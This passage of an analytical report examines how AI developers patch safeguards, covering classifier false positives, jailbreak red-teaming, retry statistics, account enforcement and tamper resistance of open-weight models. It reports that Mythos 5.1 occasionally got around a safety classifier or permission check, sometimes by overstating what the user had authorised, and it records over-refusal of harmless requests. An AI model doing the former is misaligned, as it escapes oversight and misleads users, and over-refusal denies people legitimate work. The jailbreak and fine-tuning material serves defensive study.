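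Anthropic has since moved some way towards Moussouris's position by allowing vulnerability searches in Fable 5.1, released on September 1, 2026. It still sends penetration testing (authorised attacks on a company's own systems) to weaker Opus models. The 60% improvement Anthropic reports for users of Claude Code, its coding tool, is a fall in interruptions per session, not necessarily in mistakes. The earlier rule blocked vulnerability searches deliberately, so allowing them reduces interruptions even if the classifier makes as many mistakes as before.

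The classifier also became more precise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer unintended blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, before the June patch increased their number. Anthropic still kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at hacking. Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5.

The August retuning of the biology classifier helped a different group, mainly patients and students, because its reduction of about 85% applies to elementary biology and medical questions. Professional biologists still can't use Fable for research and have to apply for access to Mythos 5.1.

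Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so the gap between their test scores roughly measures how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%, even though an Opus model took over the cybersecurity and biology tasks that Fable's classifiers stopped.

### GPT-5.6's weaker substitute

OpenAI made a similar choice for GPT-5.6 Sol and acknowledges that it causes friction for harmless users. The tenfold increase in blocked cyber activity can't be converted into a false-positive rate, because the "potentially harmful" activity included in that figure contains a lot of legitimate security work.

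Fable switches to a weaker model automatically, while OpenAI lets the user decide whether to retry on one. With either fallback, a false positive does less harm than an outright refusal. If the weaker model could handle nine in ten of the 500 harmless requests blocked each day in the earlier example, only 50 would go without a useful answer. A fallback therefore lets a developer keep a wider safety margin. It is least helpful to people with the hardest legitimate problems, who had a good reason to choose the stronger model.

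### A short instruction with a wide effect

A system-prompt change can do damage as broad as retraining can. On April 16, 2026, to make Claude Code less wordy, Anthropic added a line to its system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. The change was released along with a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, staff had tested the line for several weeks and seen no loss of quality.

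After users complained that Claude's work had got worse, Anthropic staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. In one test, a line that set a length limit lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed the line on April 20. The limit had nothing to do with safety, but safety instructions go into the same prompt and could have equally unexpected effects.

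The harness had a worse fault at the time. On March 26, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made it delete the reasoning again on every later turn, so the agent kept working but increasingly forgot why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. These checks missed the bug's effect on sessions left idle, even though ordinary code is easier to check than weights.

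New restrictions in a harness can also change what an agent tries next. In Anthropic's internal monitoring, Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around a safety classifier or a broken permission check to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. According to the system card, this and similar behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

### Undoing the damage

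Prompt changes are the easiest to undo, because engineers only have to delete the added sentence. Anthropic removed its length limit as soon as the test revealed the problem. Harness code is nearly as easy to restore, unless someone has since built on the change.

A classifier is also easy to roll back, but the previous version lets through the attack that the patch was meant to block. Anthropic could have ended the extra false alarms from its June patch immediately by reversing it, but that would have reopened the bypass in Amazon's report. To remove the false alarms and keep the protection, Anthropic had to build a more precise classifier, which arrived with Fable 5.1 two months after the patched model returned.

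Weights are the hardest to repair selectively. A developer can go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but loses every other improvement made since. Training the fault away keeps those improvements, but the experiments on emergent misalignment show that some of the fault can remain without the usual tests detecting it. But if the developer keeps a small adapter or learned prefix separate from the weights, removing it restores the original model exactly.

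All of this assumes that someone knows which change caused the problem. Anthropic had also lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on March 4. The three changes affected different users on different dates, and together they looked like a vague general decline. The company took more than a week to find the cause of the memory bug, and fixed it on April 10. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and releases changes gradually if they might make the model less capable.

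Reversing a change doesn't give users back what they lost while it was live. Anthropic believes the memory bug also made people use up their paid allowances too fast, and on April 23 it reset every subscriber's usage limits.

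## Whether a fix holds when attackers adapt

Attackers respond to a fix by looking for another way in, whereas the bugs in Claude Code stayed the same while engineers looked for them. A model can therefore handle ordinary harmful requests well and still fail on requests written to defeat it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.3% on its ordinary test with severe biology prompts, but held out only 10.3% of the time against prompts of that kind that attacker models wrote to get past GPT models. GPT-6 Astra held out 98.2% of the time on the same set. That is a large gain against attacks that already existed, but attackers can switch to new ones.

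### What testers found in GPT-5.6

OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 more intensively than for any earlier model. Its automated search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the system for over a month, and OpenAI says that before launch it mitigated everything they found.

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own tests, even though OpenAI kept changing the safeguards in response. Some worked throughout long agent tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them, and appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact.

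Each round of fixes therefore left other jailbreaks for an expert to find, and UK AISI expects that to continue. The testers could read the exact wording of the safety policy and the reasoning of the model that enforced it, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A real attacker without this help would need longer, but nobody has published an estimate of how much longer.

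### Astra improved and GPT-6.2 slipped

The results for GPT-6 Astra, two months later, look better. OpenAI's staff reran the old cybersecurity jailbreaks on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit, and none produced a qualifying result. Systematic variations on established attacks produced no successful exploits either. This is the best evidence so far that a developer's fixes can cover close variants of an attack as well as the reported version. RapidResponseBench had suggested the same, using variants that its researchers wrote in advance.

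New searches still found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and was still testing them against adapted attacks when it published the system card.

The four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, but those criteria had changed. For GPT-5.6, a jailbreak counted as universal if it drew forbidden output on several examples, and OpenAI used longer tests to decide which jailbreaks mattered most. For Astra, a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model able to do the work. Some findings that counted in July might not have met the September criteria. The red-teaming section of Astra's system card also describes no jailbreak testing by UK AISI, so there is no result from the testers who had broken GPT-5.6 every time.

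The amount of automated testing is also hard to compare. OpenAI reports 200,000 GPU-hours for one measured part of its work on Astra, but that figure excludes the computing power the attacking models used. OpenAI also says its newer attacking models find more with the same amount of computing power.

Some of Astra's added protection came from refusing more. In SecureBio's tests of the complete systems, Sol's refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and Astra's refused 82.9%. The share of harmless requests refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%.

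OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays its main findings. Resistance to jailbreaks had worsened in both new models, so OpenAI adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz describes as a partial mitigation. The regression fits the lapse in trained refusals that SecureBio found in an early variant. Because fixes can regress like this, they accumulate only if the developer keeps testing for them.

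### How long experts need

The time UK AISI's testers need to break a model's safeguards is a rough measure of whether attacks are getting harder. The British government summary *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. Testers could still bypass every system they tested in some way, and protection varied between companies.

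Later reports don't show another rise of that size:

| When | System | Time UK AISI needed |
|---|---|---|
| By late 2025 | Successive model generations | Minutes, then several hours |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Six hours |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Hours for a single exchange, days for agent tasks |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Often hours, in every round |

These times come from different companies' systems, and the testers probably had different levels of access to each. Fable's result for agent tasks may be a sign of further progress, but the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks a month later also covered long agent tasks, and testers often found these jailbreaks within hours.

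The testers' tools improved as well. According to CNAS, a technique that UK AISI developed in February 2026 made jailbreaks of closed models easier to find. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported its 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak. The time needed to find a jailbreak could stay at about six hours even if safeguards and attacks both became several times better. Measuring each change separately would require running old attacks on new models and new attacks on old models. OpenAI has done the first of these by retesting old jailbreaks on Astra.

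CNAS thinks the advantage has shifted between attackers and defenders more than once, and wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to review the balance with developers every month. That seems sensible, because a safeguard that took a week to break in January might take an afternoon to break in March, even if no one has changed it.

### What retries do to a good filter

Attackers can also simply try again. If each attempt gets through with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

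chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a filter blocks 99% of attempts, each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through (p = 0.01). The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the operator stops the account after ten attempts, that chance falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

| Attempts the filter blocks | Success within 10 attempts | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
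|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Blocking an attacker's account after ten attempts instead of 100 helps about as much as making the filter ten times as strong, and may be much easier. The benefit disappears if the attacker can open ten accounts, so it depends on how hard new accounts are to get.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the dependence can make retries either more or less effective. Someone who submits small rewordings of one failed idea gains little from each retry. In an extreme case, one attacker in 100 has a technique that always works and the other 99 have techniques that never do. The filter still blocks 99% of first attempts, but retries don't help anyone.

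Attackers who learn from each refusal do better than the formula predicts. Suppose the chance of success is 0.1% on the first attempt and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further attempt. The attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 99% chance within 100. Stopping this attacker early therefore helps far more than stopping someone who guesses at random. But a banned attacker keeps what they have learned and may start the next account with better odds. Once someone publishes a working method, other people may succeed on their first attempt.

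The security company Gray Swan measured how retries affect prompt injection by running 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded an estimated 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. If attempts were independent and the scenarios equally hard, the chance of success per attempt would be about 2.1% for Sol and 0.6% for Astra. At those rates, attackers would succeed within 100 attempts 88% of the time against Sol and 45% against Astra, reducing Astra's advantage from threefold to twofold. The actual success rates would probably rise more slowly, because attackers succeed in the easy scenarios first, leaving the hard ones.

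### Stopping the account

A blocked request gives the operator evidence that the account belongs to an attacker. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and the classifier blocks 95% of the attacker's requests but only 0.05% of anyone else's. After one blocked request, the chance that the account belongs to the attacker is about 16%. If the next request is blocked too, the chance rises to 99.7%, provided that false alarms occur at random among harmless users.

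False blocks fall more often on people who work on sensitive subjects all day. If the example also includes one account in 100 belonging to a security professional or biologist who has 20% of their requests blocked, an account with two blocks has only an 18% chance of belonging to an attacker. An automatic ban at that point would mostly hit legitimate specialists, so counting blocks works better as a trigger for a closer look than as grounds for a ban.

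OpenAI's process follows roughly that order. When an account passes a risk threshold, which varies by product, the company may send it for deeper automated review and sometimes human review. Reviewers consider several signals, including repeated attempts to chain exploits or to get laboratory help that violates policy. They can then add monitoring, block more requests, restrict access to advanced cybersecurity or biology capabilities, or suspend the account. They may also invite the user to apply for trusted access, which gives verified professionals a separate route to sensitive work.

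Business customers complicate this, because thousands of people may use OpenAI's model through one company's account. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier for each end user, so it can act against one person without cutting off everyone else. That is much harder if a company leaves the identifier out.

Astra's threat model includes users who combine individually permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products into something harmful, and attackers who take over a trusted user's account. In response, OpenAI gave its monitors more context across conversations for high-risk users. The trusted-access programme requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

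Account enforcement also does little against prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim. Banning it would punish the person whose agent read a malicious email, and the attacker may never have had an account with the provider. An operator can block a known malicious site or sender, but otherwise has to rely on the model's resistance to injected instructions and on limits on what the agent can do.

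### Is a higher cost enough?

OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. It aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. It argues that this is enough because severe harm requires many successful steps in a row. In cybersecurity, it says, the effort required grows exponentially when an attacker needs a separate jailbreak for each step.

The difficulty of an attack grows exponentially with the number of steps only if a failure ends the operation. Suppose an attack has 50 steps and each attempt at a step gets past the safeguards 10% of the time. If one block ends the attack, the chance of completing it is 0.1⁵⁰, or effectively zero. If the attacker can retry each step until it works, the whole attack takes 500 attempts on average. The exponential difficulty therefore comes from monitoring and account enforcement, which turn a failed attempt into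 a setback. With refusals alone, the work grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

A universal jailbreak removes most of that effort in either case, because the attacker develops it once and reuses it. Needing a few days of an expert's time would deter most people who want to misuse a model out of curiosity or spite, but it would hardly deter a criminal group planning a multibillion-dollar bank intrusion, one of the scenarios OpenAI plans for. How much a patch helps therefore depends a good deal on who the attacker is.

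The opposing view starts from CNAS's point that some part of a learned boundary always stays exploitable. Attackers may find that part more easily as their tools improve, and they gain more from finding it as models become more capable. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. People who take this view would rather limit what the model can do or who can use it.

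CNAS itself doesn't go that far. It thinks developers can in practice harden their defences enough to keep attacks to a minimum, and it treats limiting access as one of several responses.

Limits on access also depend partly on learned boundaries. OpenAI restricts Astra's most advanced cybersecurity work to vetted organisations through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model completed 92% of tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates a flaw) with that access, and 2.4% without it. The same model serves both groups, and trained refusals and classifiers keep the second figure low. An ordinary user with a good enough jailbreak could therefore get much of the help meant only for vetted organisations. The same is true of Fable and Mythos.

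A limit holds up better if the public service doesn't include the dangerous capability. The provider can serve the strongest model only to vetted customers and give everyone else a weaker one, or it can withhold a tool, as hard limits in the harness do. These limits also block harmless uses. They can fail through a stolen account or a bug, but an attacker can't get past them by rewording a request.

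Old jailbreaks and their close variants stopped working on Astra, which hinders attackers who depend on published methods, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that patches merely move attacks around. The evidence is much less reassuring about skilled attackers with days to spend. UK AISI's testers are attackers of that kind, and nothing published so far shows a developer keeping them out.

### Which harms can wait for a patch

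Whether making attacks harder is enough also depends on what happens between a successful attack and the fix. A short delay is tolerable if the harm is small, reversible, or slow enough for someone to interrupt. For example, the fix can wait a week if a jailbreak produces crude jokes or finds a flaw that every scanner already detects. But small harms add up when they reach everyone, as with GPT-4o's flattery.

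OpenAI used to have good reason to think it could interrupt a cyberattack because an attack took many exchanges, but agents now get through those exchanges quickly. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review and in which the testers had planted no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

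The testers had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards, so the result shows what someone could do with a complete bypass, which ordinary users don't have. But five hours is short compared with the time companies have taken to respond. Fable 5 stayed online for just over three days after its release, long enough for 14 such runs in a row. When an attack is this fast, a patch the next day protects only later victims. Protecting the first victim requires a monitor that detects the attack and stops the session while it is still running.

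People disagree more about biology, where the warning from Peng and colleagues about single harmful outputs matters most. OpenAI is less concerned about one reply getting past one layer, because it expects someone making a biological weapon to need repeated, tailored help with troubleshooting, which frequent refusals and bans would disrupt. This is plausible for a novice but less reassuring for an expert who lacks only one piece of information, and OpenAI's own threat model includes direct help to experts.

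Whether fast patching is enough depends on how much harm a jailbreak can do before it is fixed. Suppose, using invented figures, that one jailbreak lets people generate 20 scam messages a day, each costing someone $100. If the patch takes ten days, victims lose $20,000, and patching in five days would halve that. Now suppose another jailbreak creates a one-in-10,000 chance per day of an attack that kills a million people. The expected death toll would be 1,000 over ten days and still 500 over five. No realistic improvement in patching speed would make the second jailbreak acceptable. The operator would have to close off access as soon as it learned of the problem, or withhold the capability until the safeguards had survived serious attack.

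OpenAI took something like the second approach with Astra's hacking abilities. It delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and at first let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

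## Open-weight models, where outside controls can be removed

OpenAI could hold back GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities for several weeks because it kept the weights on its own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. Whoever downloads them chooses the system prompt, classifiers and tool harness, and can leave out any or all of them.

The developer can't take the copies back either, so a corrected version protects only the people who install it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that once the public can download a model, nobody can carry out "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". By contrast, OpenAI was able to replace GPT-4o's sycophantic weights in about 24 hours because it ran every copy.

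### Who receives a fix

A hospital might run an open-weight model on its own computers so that patient records never leave the building. Its engineers want every safety fix, and they can add a classifier, cut the model's permissions and install corrected weights. But the hospital stays exposed to a flaw until they learn of it and finish testing the new version. Fine-tuning the model on harmless records can also accidentally weaken its refusals.

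A hosting company runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it. It has most of the powers OpenAI has over ChatGPT, because it can filter traffic, suspend accounts and replace the weights for all its customers at once. Hosts matter most for the largest models, which few people can run themselves. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the full weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, those weights fill 1.4 terabytes, and ten of Nvidia's H200 chips could barely hold them. At the same compression, a model with 20 billion parameters needs about 10 gigabytes and fits on a good personal computer.

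Hosts can also decline to filter. Filters cost money and annoy some customers, who can find the same weights at a host without filters. A developer has some influence through the licence, and Moonshot attached a restrictive one to Kimi K3. A licence could require commercial hosts to install safety updates by a deadline, though it wouldn't stop anyone who ignores it.

An attacker with a private copy of the model faces no classifier or account ban, and nobody counts the retries. The attacker can rent servers and install the model on them, and the rental company normally sees no prompts. Using a company that hosts the model would expose the attacker to that company's monitoring.

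A patch can therefore have high reach and still miss the people it was meant to stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that hosts run 800 of a model's 1,000 copies, careful deployers run 190 and attackers run ten. If a fix gets to 90% of the hosts' copies and half of the deployers', its reach is 81.5% (720 + 95 copies). That helps a lot against accidents and against attackers who use hosted copies, but the ten private copies stay unpatched, so their exposure window never closes.

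### Trained refusals come off cheaply

A private copy still has the refusals that its developer trained into it, but the attacker can train them out again for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to make. O'Brien and colleagues found that earlier safeguards of this kind, including some designed to resist tampering, gave way within several hundred steps of further training and often within a few dozen. (A step is one update of the weights from a small batch of examples.)

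Safety training may be easy to undo because it mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge and leaves that knowledge in the weights, where a little more training can bring it back into use. If so, a lasting safeguard would have to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the most strictly filtered model, software removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which included words such as "pathogen". This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a small classifier was used late in training to put back flagged documents that looked harmless. The classifier used less than 1% as much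 computing power as the training.

The researchers tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons work but harmless in itself. Language models can often guess the correct answer from the options alone, so the researchers also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the other options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this harder version. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not appear to fall.

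To test durability, the researchers trained the models further on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much further training as the best safeguards added after pretraining. They also still lacked the filtered knowledge after training on ordinary encyclopedia text. Under that same training, circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains small adapters to scramble the model's activations on dangerous subjects, quickly stopped working. A hospital that customises its model would therefore benefit more from filtering.

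In absolute terms, 10,000 steps isn't much. Each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which comes to $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour. An attacker who can afford that can usually afford 20,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues concede this and expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and their makers deliberately kept out anything very dangerous.

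Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. An agent with web search could find such text itself. This matters less where a person could run the same search, but a model can still help by explaining and combining what it finds. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using supplied text, so the two safeguards complemented each other. No combination of safeguards withstood further training and supplied text together.

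Filtering training data also seems to suit some dangers better than others. Filtering out toxic text has sometimes produced models that were easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes. Their models were small, had no chat training and were not meant to compete with the best models of their size, so filtering may have side effects in a frontier model that it didn't have in theirs.

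A training-data filter is the slowest of the controls in the weights to patch. If the developer later learns that the filter missed a dangerous topic, the thorough remedy is to retrain the model from scratch. If the filter instead removed material that some users need, a hosted service can work around the problem more easily. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a provider could give a filtered model a database of sensitive biology and open it only to trusted users. Staff could change the access list in minutes, but this works only while the provider controls the database.

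### A challenge to the filtering result

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the same filtered and unfiltered models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They first changed the weights in a way that takes little compute and leaves every answer the same but alters how fast the model learns. They then trained each model on biology questions for 293 updates.

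| Model | Correct on the training questions | Correct on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

After the change, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one. The last row weakens the original result just as much, because a model trained on all the dangerous text could appear about as resistant as one trained on none of it. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance.

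That conclusion goes somewhat beyond their figures. On unseen questions, the filtered model still trailed by 6 points, down from about 15. The experiment had three runs per model, whose results typically varied by several points, and it used far fewer steps than the original. Still, it shows that slow recovery under one kind of further training does not mean recovery will always be slow.

Rosati and colleagues also give a theoretical reason, which a model with a single weight illustrates. Suppose a dangerous fact is either +1 or −1, the model's answer is simply its weight, and each training example moves the weight a fraction η of the way towards a target. The weight starts at 0. The model sees the fact once and then n harmless examples whose target is 0:

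final weight = η × (1 − η)ⁿ × fact

With η = 0.1 and n = 50, the final weight is about +0.0005 or −0.0005. Its sign still completely reveals the fact, but the model gives almost the same answer as one that never saw the fact, and both need practically the same number of steps to learn it. How much information a model contains and how quickly it can learn are different properties, so removing information doesn't let a developer guarantee how quickly the model can learn.

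### Training meant to resist tampering

Other researchers have tried to build in resistance after pretraining. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR, which simulates attempts to retrain the model and adjusts the weights so that those attempts make little progress. Early results looked strong, but a year later O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate, and because outside tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities.

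*A Few Steps Further* (2026) recounts that repeating the tests with another random seed, or with ordinary changes to the training set-up, was enough to overturn the early findings for TAR and a similar method, RepNoise. It also reports that the six defences it tested weakened as training continued. Its main advice to testers is to train for more steps, because the attacker alone decides how long to train, and hardly any realistic attacker has the compute for 100 steps but not 1,000.

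Researchers have also lacked a common test. *TamperBench* (2026), which covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering, describes a reproducibility crisis, because each research group had chosen its own attacks and measures. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) says that current safeguards typically fail across the range of changes that a downloader can make. Filtering still has the best published results of these methods, even after the challenge from Rosati and colleagues, but no method so far lets a developer publish a dangerous model and rely on its weights to keep it safe.

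### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot applied a form of data removal to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a near-frontier model and the successor to Kimi K3. During training, the company noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*, 2026).

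The company also did something unusual and published a comparison with a version trained without the removal. Its test gave each model three attempts to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |
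| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Extra attempts could also make up the difference. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, the released model would need five attempts per task instead of three to overtake the unfiltered one, and would then solve 94% of tasks. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so it may need more attempts, but someone with a private copy can keep trying.

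This experiment differed from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so the model inherited whatever K3 had learned about security. Hacking also draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A developer can remove facts about a pathogen without making a model worse at history, but it can hardly remove the ability to find bugs, because customers need that ability when they use the model to fix code.

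The published scores don't measure how quickly further training on security data would restore the missing 9.5 points. They also don't show that an ordinary refusal can be made permanent, because Moonshot tried to reduce an ability, not to teach the model to refuse.

The removal did better when judged by Moonshot's stated aim. The model did not beat DeepSeek's open model on this test with its score of 81%, but would have with 90.5%. Moonshot says the released model also trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier considers the reasoning serious and openly argued, but notes that it rests on an internal test that outsiders can't check.

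An outside evaluation, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported in December that the two models performed similarly on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one. No earlier open-weight model had reached that level. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to a small, selected group in June. On this evidence, about five months later anyone could download a model with comparable hacking ability, even though its developer had deliberately reduced that ability.

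### Testing before anyone can download the model

Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer fix every copy. Tests before release therefore have to cover what other people could turn the model into, as well as how it behaves at release. OpenAI did this in August 2025 for gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in years. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company acted as an attacker would and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI trained the biology version on relevant tasks with access to the web, and the cybersecurity version on hacking exercises.

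Both versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below "High", the company's threshold for serious risk in these fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and agreed that the larger model had not reached that threshold, even with the help of OpenAI's own training tools. The company also found that, on most biology tests, some other open model that people could already download scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release.

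This kind of test suits open weights better than counting refusals, because it assumes that the attacker has already removed the refusals. But it doesn't set a hard upper limit on the model's abilities, because someone may find a better training method a year later and try it on the old weights, which will still be available. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that a small amount of further training and longer reasoning can together raise a model's abilities well above those advertised.

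Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. As of August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes requiring them. Even ordinary safety results are scarce. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 releases by nine leading Chinese companies and could match 31 to a published safety result. Only nine of the releases had one by launch. The count includes closed models, and the companies may have run tests that they kept private.

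Government testers have filled part of the gap. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. UK AISI's finding on K3.1 Pro was much more worrying. It appeared about a month after the weights were released, too late to change the release but still useful as a warning to defenders.

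Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4. During those 12 days it could still have changed or withdrawn the model. A simple improvement would be for developers to lengthen this period and give outside testers supervised access to the weights. A developer could then fix any problems the testers found while it still controlled every copy.

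### gpt-oss-safeguard for willing deployers

People who want safeguards around an open model need their own classifier. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two open-weight classifiers that OpenAI released in October 2025. They read a written policy along with the text to judge, reason about how the policy applies, and return a label. Changing a rule in a conventional classifier requires retraining it, but with these models, someone who runs a forum for teenagers can tighten the rule on dieting advice by editing a paragraph of the policy.

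That makes the policy as quick to patch as a system prompt, and the deployer doesn't have to send users' messages to another company. The models also output their reasoning, which helps staff see why a harmless message triggered a block, though OpenAI warns that this reasoning can include made-up content.

In OpenAI's own test, the models had to judge each text under several policies at once, and an answer counted only if every label was right:

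| Model | All labels correct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |

These scores look poor mainly because the test is strict. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that got 93% of individual labels right would get all ten right only 48% of the time. Comparing the scores with those of the internal tool is more informative. It does better than the public one, but not by a wide margin. The small safeguard model roughly matched GPT-5, a far larger system.

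OpenAI names two limits. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and reasoning about every message is slow and takes a lot of compute. OpenAI uses a cascade to reduce the compute its internal tool needs, and a deployer could do the same.

The safeguard models were also tested in chat, although OpenAI doesn't intend them for that use. When a user's message tried to override the operator's instructions, the larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both worse than the models they came from. The text that a classifier judges may contain the same kind of trick, so a deployer should test the classifier against it before relying on the labels.

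gpt-oss-safeguard gives hospitals, forums and hosting companies something close to the updatable classifiers that closed developers have. It does nothing about the attacker, who simply won't install it.

### What a developer gives up, and what users gain

Some arguments for releasing model weights are about patching. A user who holds the weights can repair faults, including excessive refusals, without waiting for the vendor. Wei (2026) argues in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* that closed models aren't inherently safer, because a Chinese model helped stop the attack on Hugging Face. Moonshot makes the related argument that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that nobody else looks at.

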